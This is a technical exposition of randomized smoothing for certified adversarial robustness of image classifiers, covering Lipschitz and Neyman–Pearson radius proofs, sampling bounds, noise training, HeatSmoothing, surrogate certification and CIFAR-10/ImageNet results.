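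The Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(f_σ), 1/σ, falls as σ rises because more noise gives a smoother function. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) writes the same theorem as "σΦ⁻¹(f_σ) is 1-Lipschitz", which is easy to misremember as saying that Φ⁻¹(f_σ) has constant σ. The step function again provides a check, because smoothing it gives Φ(x/σ), and Φ⁻¹(Φ(x/σ)) = x/σ has slope 1/σ everywhere.

### The certified radius

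Let class A have the highest smoothed probability at x, p_A, and let the runner-up have p_B. When the input moves by δ, Φ⁻¹ of A's probability falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and Φ⁻¹ of any other class's probability rises by at most the same amount. Class A therefore stays ahead as long as 2‖δ‖/σ < Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which means that the prediction cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

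The theorem holds for any f with outputs between 0 and 1, so f can be a hard vote, as in Cohen and colleagues' classifier, or a softmax probability. *MACER* (2020) applies the formula to averaged softmax probabilities. The noise level must be the same at x and x+δ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* lets σ depend on the input, so its theorem assumes that σ stays constant throughout the certified ball.

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the radius is 0.73. People often replace p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) and reduces the radius here to 0.64. The simpler formula certifies nothing when p_A is below one half, but the full formula still gives a radius of 0.15 when p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.2. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, note that the difference matters most at high noise,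 which spreads the probability over many classes.

These radii are much smaller than the noise, which has length 97 for a large colour image at σ = 0.25. The noise is that long because it moves every coordinate independently by a small amount. Along any one direction, it typically moves the image by only about σ, whereas an adversary can put the whole perturbation into one direction. The formula doesn't contain d, so a larger image doesn't have a larger radius just because of its size. But Cohen and colleagues observe that σ can be larger for higher-resolution images before the noise hides their content, which increases the radius.

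A certificate of this kind does not show that the prediction is right. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that is confidently wrong at x is guaranteed to stay wrong nearby.

### The Neyman–Pearson proof

Cohen and colleagues derived the same radius before the Lipschitz proof appeared, by directly comparing the noise around two inputs. Other researchers had already proved smaller radii, one using differential privacy and the other using information theory.

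1. Fix a perturbation δ. Noisy copies of x follow a Gaussian centred on x, and noisy copies of x+δ follow the same Gaussian centred on x+δ. The base classifier returns A with probability at least p_A on the first.
2. At a point z, the second density divided by the first is exp(δ·(z−x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²). This ratio depends only on how far z lies along δ.
3. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies the worst case. Among all regions with probability p_A under the first Gaussian, the one with the lowest probability under the second contains the points where the ratio is smallest. That region is the half-space δ·(z−x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A).
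4. Under the second Gaussian, this half-space has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), so A gets at least that share of the votes at x+δ. The same argument with a half-space at the opposite end limits each other class to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The first number exceeds the second exactly when ‖δ‖ < R.

The proof gives a lower bound on a class's share of the votes after a perturbation, as well as the radius. At σ = 0.5, a class with 90% of the votes still has at least 75% of the votes after any perturbation of length 0.3.

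### In what sense the radius is tight

Cohen and colleagues prove that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities p_A and p_B at x alone. For any perturbation δ longer than R, the half-spaces in their proof give a base classifier that has exactly those probabilities at x, but whose smoothed version does not predict class A at x+δ. The actual network may be far more robust than this classifier.

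The radius is also exact for any two-class linear classifier. An input at distance D from the boundary has p_A = Φ(D/σ), so the formula gives R = D at every noise level. Voting over noise doesn't move a linear boundary, so a perturbation just longer than D can cross it.

At the other extreme, the true radius can be infinite while R is almost zero. One example has a single input, σ = 1, and a base classifier that returns class 2 for inputs between −0.613 and 0.613 and class 1 elsewhere. At x = 0, class 1 gets 54% of the votes. Its share rises as x moves away from zero, because the Gaussian then puts less mass on the middle interval. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 everywhere, but the certified radius at zero is 0.1. Bringing class 1's share at zero closer to 50% from above makes the certified radius as small as desired.

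Measuring the slope would reveal this difference. The smoothed probability has zero gradient at x = 0 by symmetry, while the half-space with the same 54% probability has a gradient of about 0.40. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the best possible certificate from the class probability and the gradient norm.

### Estimating the probabilities

Sampling only estimates p_A, so a practical certificate needs a lower confidence bound on it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure first draws 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, computes a lower bound on p_A from the votes, and returns σΦ⁻¹ of that bound as the radius. The chance that this radius is too large is at most 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists the computation this sampling requires as one of the method's two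 main limitations.

The sample size also caps the certified radius. If the classifier labels all n copies A, the lower bound on the probability of A, at risk α, is α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993 and the certified radius is about 3.8σ, even if the true radius is infinite.

Averaged softmax probabilities need a different confidence bound, because each sample is a number between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts √(log(1/α)/(2n)) from the sample average, which is 0.019 for n = 10,000 and α = 0.001. Delattre and colleagues (2023) use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which subtracts less when the sample variance is low. With the same n and α, it subtracts about 0.006 if the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1.

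The full two-class radius requires bounds on all the classes at once. The standard method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed risk α by the number of classes, which makes the bounds much looser with ImageNet's thousand classes. Dividing α by two, to cover only the winner and the runner-up, is invalid because the samples determine which class is the runner-up. Delattre and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample to dividing by two and propose using a first set of samples to group the unlikely classes together. On ImageNet this typically left three to five groups, so the correction divided α by three to five.

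### Logits and networks with a known Lipschitz constant

Smoothing alone does not limit how fast unbounded outputs such as logits can change. For example, f(x) = 1000x equals its own Gaussian average, so its slope is still 1000 after smoothing at any σ. If the logits stay within a known range, the slope of the smoothed logits is at most 0.40/σ times the width of that range. For logits between −10 and 10 and σ = 0.5, this bound is about 16, compared with 0.80 for probabilities.

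A certified radius can also come from a Lipschitz constant L of the base network, which smoothing never increases. Brau and colleagues explain that any classifier whose score vector has Lipschitz constant L has a certified radius of at least the gap between its two highest scores divided by √2·L. One run of the network is enough to compute the gap. For smoothed probabilities, the vector constant is 1/(σ√π), so the radius is at least 1.25σ(p_A − p_B).

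When f both stays between 0 and 1 and has constant L, the two limits combine into something better than either. A function with finite L can't be a step. The steepest smoothed function now comes from a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 with slope L over a width of 1/L. The gradient of its average is the average of its gradient, which is L times the probability that the noise lands on the ramp. With the ramp centred on x, this gives

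‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ L · P(|Z| ≤ 1/(2Lσ)) = L erf(1/(2√2 Lσ)),

where Z is a standard normal number and erf is the error function. Delattre and colleagues proved the bound in 2023 with the reflection argument, replacing the limit of 1 on the difference between mirrored outputs by the smaller of 1 and 2L|u·ε|. They also showed that the ramp attains it.

The combined constant approaches 0.40/σ when Lσ is large and L when Lσ is small. It improves most on the smaller of these limits when the two are equal. At σ = 0.5 and L = 0.80, both limits are 0.80 and the combined constant is 0.63, so the radius from the linear bound is about a quarter longer.

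*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) also derives a smaller constant for f_σ from the fact that a Lipschitz f cannot be a step function. Delattre and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to Φ⁻¹(f_σ), where the improvement is largest at low confidence and fades when the prediction is very confident or σ is large. These results require a proven value of L. The easy proof multiplies the constants of all the layers, but for an ordinary deep network the product is too large to be useful. For the standard 110-layer networks in the 2025 paper, it ranged from billions to trillions. Delattre and colleagues instead used local estimates found by gradient ascent, and they describe the resulting radii as approximations because such a search can miss the steepest point.

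### A low noisy loss limits the smoothed gradient

So far the bounds have used the range of the outputs. The variance under noise gives another, which also works for unbounded outputs. Take c = f_σ(x) in the gradient formula and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

u·∇f_σ(x) = E[(u·ε)(f(x+ε) − f_σ(x))]/σ² ≤ σ · sd(f(x+ε))/σ²,

where sd is the standard deviation over the noise. Since this holds in every direction u,

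‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ sd(f(x+ε))/σ.

Combined with the Gaussian Poincaré inequality, it places the variance between two squared slopes when f has a gradient almost everywhere and no jumps:

σ²‖∇f_σ(x)‖² ≤ Var f(x+ε) ≤ σ²E‖∇f(x+ε)‖².

The lower limit depends on the slope of the average, and the upper limit depends on the slopes of the base network. For a linear function, the two limits and the quantity they bound are equal.

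The noisy squared loss S at x is (f_σ(x) − y)² plus this variance, so the variance is at most S, and

‖∇f_σ(x)‖ ≤ √S/σ.

With S = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the smoothed network's gradient at x is at most 0.2. This bound directly links the quantity that noise training reduces to the smoothed network's sensitivity. For the ripple 0.1 sin(50x) with σ = 0.1 and label 0, the loss is 0.005, so the smoothed ripple's slope is at most 0.71. Its actual slope is below 0.00002, while the base network's slope reaches 5.

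A gradient bound at one point doesn't control what happens a finite distance away, but a similar argument does. Averaging f around x+δ is the same as averaging f around x with each draw weighted by the density ratio from step 2 of the Neyman–Pearson proof. The weights have mean 1 and variance exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1, so Cauchy–Schwarz gives

|f_σ(x+δ) − f_σ(x)| ≤ √S · √(exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1).

With S = 0.01 and σ = 0.5 again, a perturbation of length 0.25 changes the smoothed output by at most 0.053, and one of length 0.5 by at most 0.13. At length 1 the bound rises to 0.73, because the exponential grows quickly once ‖δ‖ exceeds σ.

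### From a noisy loss to a radius

For classification, the Jensen bound and the Lipschitz theorems together turn a cross-entropy value into a guarantee that small enough input changes won't alter the smoothed prediction. The guarantee is derived entirely from proved inequalities. Suppose the noisy cross-entropy at x is exactly 0.1 at σ = 0.5. The smoothed probability of the correct class is then at least exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905. That class is certain to remain the top prediction while its probability exceeds ½, and the Lipschitz theorems give a minimum distance the input must move before that probability can fall by 0.405.

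The Φ⁻¹ theorem gives a radius of at least 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.905) ≈ 0.65. The sharp linear constant gives a lower bound of 0.405/0.80 ≈ 0.51, and the looser constant from Salman and colleagues gives 0.25. The table repeats the calculation for other losses, again at σ = 0.5.

| Noisy cross-entropy at x | Smoothed probability, at least | Radius from Φ⁻¹ | Radius from 0.40/σ | Radius from 0.80/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
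| 0.01 | 0.990 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.741 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.549 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Salman and colleagues say that their linear and Φ⁻¹ bounds agree when the gap between the classes is small. The last row shows that this is true only with the sharp constant. At high confidence the linear bounds are weaker than the Φ⁻¹ bounds, because they allow the smoothed function to fall at its steepest slope all the way from p to ½.

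These radii apply to a classifier that averages probabilities. For one that counts votes, a loss of 0.1 means that at most 0.1/log 2 ≈ 14.4% of the votes are wrong, so the Φ⁻¹ theorem gives a radius of 0.53. In both cases, the guarantee is for the correct class, because the loss is computed from the true label.

In practice, the noisy loss is an expectation that must be estimated from samples, with a confidence bound. This is difficult for cross-entropy because a rare draw can have a very large loss that a finite sample misses. Averaging the correct-class probability instead avoids this problem, because that probability always lies between 0 and 1. If 10,000 draws average 0.905, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.886 with 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius from 0.65 to 0.60.

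An average loss of 0.1 over a data set doesn't certify any particular input. For example, two inputs in a hundred could have a loss of 5 and the rest a loss of zero, and for those two the bound on the correct-class probability is only 0.007. The average does limit how many inputs can have a high loss. At σ = 0.5, a noisy loss of at most −log Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.37 guarantees a radius of at least 0.25. At most 0.1/0.37, or about 27%, of the inputs can exceed that loss, so at least about 73% have a radius of 0.25 or more.

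## Whether the bounds cover the trained network itself

The Lipschitz theorems limit how fast the smoothed network f_σ can change. Many people train with noise but then run only the base network f, once on each clean input, and the theorems do not apply to f. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the base classifier "may lack" the smoothed classifier's stability.

A noise-trained network may still be hard to fool. Brau and colleagues distinguish robustness from certifiability and point out that a network trained with heavy augmentation can be robust even if nobody can prove it.

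### Reasons to expect a smooth base network

With squared loss, training with noise penalises the variance of the base network's output, which makes the output flatter around the data when σ is small. In a linear network, f and f_σ are the same function, so every bound on one holds for the other.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested how closely real classifiers resemble linear ones. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies. A linear classifier with that error rate would have its nearest error at a distance of 2.33σ, which is also the certified radius of the smoothed classifier. They searched for the base network's nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that moves the input in small steps that raise the loss. On CIFAR-10 and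 ImageNet, most distances were close to the linear prediction. Noise training moved the errors further away on average, and adversarial training, which uses worst-case perturbations instead of random ones, moved them further still.

This is encouraging for typical images, but each point in the comparison is a median over 50 images, so individual images can be much less robust. An attack also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error. In one example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. The linear prediction puts the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246, but the attack found one at 0.189. By the Neyman–Pearson bound, the poodle class gets at most about 23% of the smoothed network's votes at that point, although the base network labels it a poodle.

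The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality does apply directly to the base network, but it gives an upper limit on robustness. If f misclassifies a share μ < ½ of noisy copies, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a misclassified input. With μ = 1% and σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length 5.5. A low error rate under noise is therefore necessary for robustness around noisy images, but the inequality does not show that it is sufficient.

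*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) found that training with Gaussian noise alone made base networks somewhat more robust, mainly by widening the gap between the logits and slightly reducing the gradient of that gap. The gradient fell sharply only when noise was combined with label smoothing, which replaces the target probabilities 0 and 1 with less extreme values.

### A counterexample with two training points

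The kernel-regression example has two training points, with label 0 at x = 0 and label 1 at x = 1. When σ = 0.1, the function that minimizes the noisy squared loss is the logistic curve h*, whose slope at the midpoint is 1/(4σ²) = 25. Smoothing a function with outputs between 0 and 1 gives a slope of at most 0.40/σ, or about 4, so h* is not the smoothed version of any such function at this noise level. A network that reached the minimum of the noisy loss would have a maximum slope about six times the Lipschitz bound.

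For two points at distance D, the slope is D/(4σ²), which exceeds the bound when D is above about 1.6σ. The formula holds in any number of dimensions because only the component of the noise along the line between the points matters. For two images at distance 10 with σ = 0.5, the slope is 10 and the bound is 0.80.

The noisy loss is nearly the same for h* as for much steeper functions. For example, a hard step at ½ has no finite Lipschitz constant, but its noisy squared loss is only about 0.0000003, because the noise must exceed five standard deviations to move a training point across the step.

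However, the steep slope does not make the training points vulnerable. The curve h* rises from 0.01 to 0.99 between z = 0.454 and z = 0.546, and its slope at both training points is below 10⁻¹⁹. An attacker has to move either point by 0.5 to change its class, and no classifier can do better for both points at once. A certificate based on the global Lipschitz constant of 25 would give a radius of only 0.02 at x = 0, where the output is 0.5 below the decision threshold. Only inputs in or near the steep region, such as one at z = 0.49, are vulnerable.

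### The region that training does not sample

In high dimensions, training on noisy inputs gives little information about how the network behaves very close to a clean input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 the noise has a typical length of 27.7, with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The probability that a noisy copy lands within distance 1 of the clean image is below 10⁻³⁷⁰⁰. In practice, training never samples this region, although it contains the clean image and most of the small perturbations an attacker would try.

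A network can therefore have a low noisy loss and still misclassify every training image. Suppose the smoothed version of a noise-trained network gives the correct class 99% of the votes at every training image. Changing the network to return a wrong class, with a finite loss, everywhere within distance 1 of each training image would leave the noisy loss and the votes the same to thousands of decimal places, because noisy copies of the 50,000 training images almost never land in these balls. The smoothed classifier would still have a certified radius of 1.16 at each training image, so it would be correct throughout each ball, even though the base network is wrong everywhere in it.

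Gradient descent is very unlikely to find such a function. Networks that classify noisy photographs well often classify clean ones well too, but this depends on how the architecture and training procedure lead the network to generalize from noisy inputs. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) reports that networks can overfit to a particular noise level. Its larger networks had lower training error on noisy inputs but higher test error on clean images and at other noise levels. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) also warns that strong noise can reduce accuracy on noise-free images.

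Varying the noise level during training helps constrain the network near clean inputs. Ford and colleagues drew σ uniformly between zero and an upper limit for each noisy image, so the objective is an average of noisy losses at many levels. With a limit of 0.4, about 4.5% of noisy copies are within distance 1 of the clean CIFAR-10 image. But the noise directions are still random, and an attacker can choose the worst one.

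### Why the general bound on f − f_σ is weak

If f were provably close to f_σ, the theorems would carry over with a small correction. Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L. Then

|f(x) − f_σ(x)| ≤ E|f(x) − f(x+ε)| ≤ L E‖ε‖ ≤ Lσ√d.

*Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* proves this bound for convex functions and shows that it is tight up to a constant factor. The argument above works without convexity.

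For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the bound is 27.7L. Even at L = 0.80 it allows a difference of 22, although two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The bound falls to 0.1 only if L is at most 0.0036. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 are at most √3072 ≈ 55.4 apart, so a function with this L can change by at most 0.2 between them, which makes it almost useless as a classifier.

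The bound is weak because it has to hold even when every noise vector changes the output in the same direction, at the full rate L. Most functions don't behave this way. For a linear function, the changes from ε and −ε cancel, so f_σ(x) = f(x). But the function f(z) = L‖z − x‖ comes close to the worst case. It is 0 at the clean input x and about 27.7L on noisy copies at σ = 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.35L. A low output variance under noise therefore does not make f(x) close to f_σ(x).

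### Averaging many predictions at test time

The most direct remedy is to deploy the smoothed classifier, as in randomized smoothing. The theorems then apply to the deployed classifier, apart from sampling error.

Predicting a class takes far fewer copies than certifying a radius. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies per prediction, and each prediction took 0.15 seconds. Their procedure abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead, so it has less than a 0.1% chance of returning a class other than the true winner of the vote. It abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

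An attacker can exploit this with a perturbation inside the certified radius that leaves the winner of the exact vote unchanged but brings the vote shares of the top two classes so close together that the procedure usually abstains. An application that always needs an answer therefore needs a larger margin than the certified radius provides.

Certifying a radius took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 of the larger ImageNet photographs takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Methods that stop sampling early on easy images help only moderately. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, two such methods used averages of 5,883 and 7,281 copies per image, compared with a fixed budget of 10,000.

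### Training one network to imitate its average

Campbell and colleagues tried to remove the sampling by training a single network v whose output on a clean input approximates the Gaussian average of f. Their method, HeatSmoothing, uses the heat equation from the background section. It starts from an accurate network f⁰ = f, discards the labels, and retrains in n steps. At step k, the new network minimises

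E[½‖v(x) − fᵏ(x)‖² + λ(σ²/2n)‖∇v(x)‖²]

over clean inputs x. The first term keeps v close to the previous network, the second flattens it, and λ adjusts the balance between them. The final network needs only one run per prediction.

If the inputs are spread evenly over space, a function that minimises ½‖v − fᵏ‖² + (c/2)‖∇v‖² satisfies v − fᵏ = cΔv. This is one step of the backward Euler method for the heat equation. Reaching time σ²/2 in n steps requires c = σ²/(2n), but the published loss has c = λσ²/n, so even at λ = 1 it doubles the variance of the smoothing. The CIFAR-10 experiment used σ = 0.1 and λ = 5, so an exact minimiser would approximate smoothing at a noise level of 0.32, not 0.1. Campbell and colleagues introduced λ because the first term was much larger than the gradient term early in training.

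The number of steps also affects the Lipschitz constant. With the correct coefficient, five exact steps smooth a hard step function to a maximum slope of 0.43/σ, close to the Gaussian limit of 0.40/σ. A single step gives 0.71/σ, because it averages over a more sharply peaked distribution than a Gaussian. Real images are also far from evenly spread, which changes the equation, and a finite network trained on finite data only approximates the equation's solution.

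Whether v has a guarantee depends on its imitation error. Suppose v's correct-class probability is within η of f_σ's everywhere near x, and equals p at x itself. Then f_σ's probability is at least p − η at x, and v's remains above ½ as long as f_σ's is above ½ + η. By the Φ⁻¹ theorem, v's prediction is safe within a radius of

σ(Φ⁻¹(p − η) − Φ⁻¹(½ + η)).

At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64 for a perfect imitation, 0.46 for η = 0.05, 0.29 for η = 0.1 and zero for η = 0.2. A small average error on test images does not guarantee these radii, because an attacker can look for a nearby point where the imitation is poor.

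HeatSmoothing comes with no bound on η. Campbell and colleagues judge the imitation by the certified radius, but this is an indirect measure, since a network that returns the same class everywhere gets the largest possible radius. They also estimate the radius by running v on noisy copies, so the certificate applies to a vote over v's noisy predictions rather than to one run of v. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image on a CPU therefore took almost as long as with the sampled classifier (13.6 seconds compared with 13.7), although classifying it took 0.005 seconds compared with 0.048.

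### What the HeatSmoothing experiments found

On CIFAR-10, the five retraining steps took 200 passes through the data each, five times as long as training the original network. The first ImageNet run ended early for lack of time, and the resulting network had lower certified accuracy than the sampled classifiers. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Boot Camp*, Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020) retrained an ImageNet network for a single pass, again without labels. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones, was 86.1%, compared with 85.3% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier and 78.8% for Salman and colleagues' adversarially trained one.

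The table gives the median length of the successful perturbations that two attacks, PGD and DDN, found. Larger values suggest a more robust classifier. On ImageNet, an attack succeeded only if it pushed the correct class out of the top five predictions.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DDN | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeatSmoothing, one run | 0.77 | 0.54 | 2.76 | 1.07 |
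| Noise training, averaged | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.68 | 1.21 |
| Adversarial training with noise, averaged | 0.77 | 0.48 | 3.56 | 1.15 |
| No defence, one run | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 0.86 |

HeatSmoothing performs about as well as the averaged classifiers in these tests, but the tests are not very informative. On CIFAR-10, DDN needed a slightly larger perturbation to fool the undefended network than to fool the noise-trained average. On ImageNet, DDN fooled HeatSmoothing with perturbations less than half as large as PGD's, so the PGD figures greatly overstate the distance to the nearest error. The attacks on the averaged classifiers also estimated gradients from 25 noisy copies on ImageNet and 100 on CIFAR-10, which may have made those attacks weaker.

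The follow-up also applied its retraining to an adversarially trained ImageNet network and raised the median certified radius from 0.08 to 0.42. This gain may not come from the gradient penalty, because the ImageNet version adds Gaussian noise to half of the training images and trains the network to reproduce its predictions for the clean versions, which is a form of noise training.

### Predicting the vote from a single run

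More recent methods learn to predict the result of the vote directly. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the class counts that sampling would produce. RRISE improves the surrogate's training and corrects for the surrogate's errors.

1. Run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the share of votes for each class.
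2. Start the surrogate as a copy of the base classifier, and train its last part to predict these shares from the clean image.
3. On separate calibration images, measure how far the surrogate's top probability q exceeds a lower confidence bound on the true vote share of the same class.
4. Choose an offset δ that covers this excess on a large enough share of the calibration images. For a new image, return the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − δ).

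Park and colleagues compared this with sampling 10,000 copies of each test image. On CIFAR-10, 70.3% of images were both correctly classified and certified with a positive radius using the surrogate, compared with 70.9% using sampling. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 33.9% and 34.8%. With the same correction, the older surrogate reached only 17.8% on CIFAR-100. The preparation takes a lot of computation, and RRISE needed less in total than fixed sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 test images. Compared with the methods that stop early, it needed less only after around 200,000.

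The guarantee is weaker than the one from sampling. In their main comparison, Park and colleagues allowed both methods a failure rate of 25%, whereas Cohen and colleagues allowed 0.1%. For RRISE the rate is also an average over images, so failures could be concentrated among the images that receive a certificate. The proof requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

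That last condition matters most under attack. When RRISE certifies a clean image x, it guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same class throughout a ball around x. If an attacker submits a perturbed image from that ball, the deployed system runs the surrogate on it, and no theorem limits how much the surrogate's output has changed. The calibration does not cover this image either, because the attacker chose it to cause an error. Sampling the vote at the perturbed image would restore the protection, but would require the computation that the surrogate avoids.

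### Building the bound into the network

A network can have a guarantee for a single run if the Lipschitz constants of its layers are known. The product of these constants is too large to be useful for an ordinary deep network, but it is 1 if every layer has constant 1, as ReLU already does. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Brau and colleagues survey ways to keep it at 1. One is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and use exp(θ − θᵀ) as the weights, which is always orthogonal and so preserves lengths.

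With L = 1, a gap of 0.5 between the top two scores gives a certified radius of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35. This calculation doesn't use a Gaussian average, so it has no sampling or imitation error. However, training has to produce large gaps as well as correct answers, because small gaps give valid certificates with radii close to zero. A common choice is a hinge loss that penalises any training example whose gap is below √2 times the desired radius.

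The constraint also restricts the architecture, whereas randomized smoothing works with any base classifier. Standard attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply functions of the input together. Replacements with finite constants exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

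## Controlled experiments: how noise-trained networks behave

Most researchers who later studied noise training compare their results with an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, who trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet at several noise levels. They then certified each network's vote at its training noise level, using 100,000 noisy copies per image.

Their main measure is certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0, this is the accuracy of the vote on clean images, with abstentions counted as errors.

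### Accuracy against radius

The table gives their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, at radii from 0 to 1.5.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 14 |

More noise gives larger certified radii but lower accuracy on unperturbed inputs. As σ increases from 0.25 to 1.0, accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls from 77% to 47%, while certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rises from 0% to 22%.

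The zeros come from the sampling. Even when the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, the procedure certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, which is 0.95 at σ = 0.25. It therefore could not certify any image at radius 1.0 at that noise level, however robust the classifier was.

The table also shows how consistently the base networks classify an image under noise. By the radius formula, a radius of r requires the correct class to win a share Φ(r/σ) of the votes, which is 84% when r = σ. The correct class reached that share on 61% of the test images at σ = 0.25, 43% at σ = 0.5, and 22% at σ = 1.0. Doubling σ doubles the radius for a given vote share, but fewer images reach that share.

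ImageNet shows the same trade-off. Accuracy on clean images was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.0. The best certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0, 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. The paper's summary table attributes the 19% to σ = 0.5, but this must be an error, because the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.5 is 1.9, and the detailed table lists the 19% under σ = 1.0. The ImageNet figures are based on 500 images, so each has a standard error of about two percentage points.

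These radii are small in everyday terms. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by 255, or a thousand pixels by 8 each.

### When the training noise and the test noise differ

Cohen and colleagues also fixed the prediction noise at σ = 0.5 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy was lower whenever the two levels differed, and training with too little noise seemed to reduce it more than training with too much.

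*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* compares networks trained with and without noise on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Certified accuracy is much lower for those trained only on clean images.

A mismatch in noise level hurts because noise vectors at different levels have different lengths. On CIFAR-10, their length is about 14 at σ = 0.25 and about 28 at σ = 0.5, with very little spread, so a network trained at one level gets no training on inputs from the other. This does not explain why too much noise does less harm than too little, since the two sets of inputs are equally far apart in both cases. The asymmetry must come from how networks generalise between noise levels.

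This experiment did not test noise-trained networks with a single run on a clean image, where the test noise is zero and the mismatch with training is extreme.

### Attacking the average

An attack gives an upper bound on a classifier's robust accuracy. If it fools the classifier on 40% of images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a stronger attack might lower that bound. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, apart from a small allowance for sampling error, and it stays valid even if someone invents a stronger attack.

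Cohen and colleagues attacked their smoothed classifiers by searching for a perturbation that maximised the average loss over noise, using 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps. They noted that this was not an attacker's true objective. Salman and colleagues instead maximised the loss computed from the average probability, and their attack worked much better.

The noisy loss is useful for training because it is an upper bound on the smoothed network's loss, so lowering it also lowers the highest value that the smoothed network's loss can take. It is a poor objective for attacks because an attacker can raise the bound without raising the smoothed network's loss.

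Consider two perturbations of the same image, with two classes:

- Perturbation A leaves the correct class with probability 0.9 on 95% of noisy copies, but cuts it to one in a billion on the other 5%. The average loss is 1.14. The average probability is still 0.855, with a loss of 0.16, and the correct class wins 95% of the votes.
- Perturbation B gives the correct class probability 0.4 on every copy. Both losses are 0.92, and the correct class loses every vote.

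An attacker who maximises the loss of the average prediction picks B, which succeeds. Maximising the average loss instead leads to A, which fails, and using more noisy copies does not help because they only make the estimate of the wrong objective more accurate.

The strength of the better attack depends heavily on the number of copies. With a single copy, the average probability is just the probability on that copy, so the two objectives coincide. Salman and colleagues found that their attack with one copy was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base network, but it became stronger as they added copies, up to about 128. An evaluation with only one copy would therefore have overstated the robustness of the same classifiers.

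### Training against that attack

Salman and colleagues then used the attack in training, running each noise-training step on the perturbed image. They kept Cohen and colleagues' architectures and certification procedure. The table compares the best certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at each radius.

| Training | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only (Cohen and colleagues) | 61 | 43 | 22 | 7 |
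| Noise at adversarial inputs | 73 | 58 | 38 | 18 |
| The same, after pre-training on small ImageNet images | 80 | 62 | 38 | 19 |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0. Accuracy on clean images sometimes fell a little.

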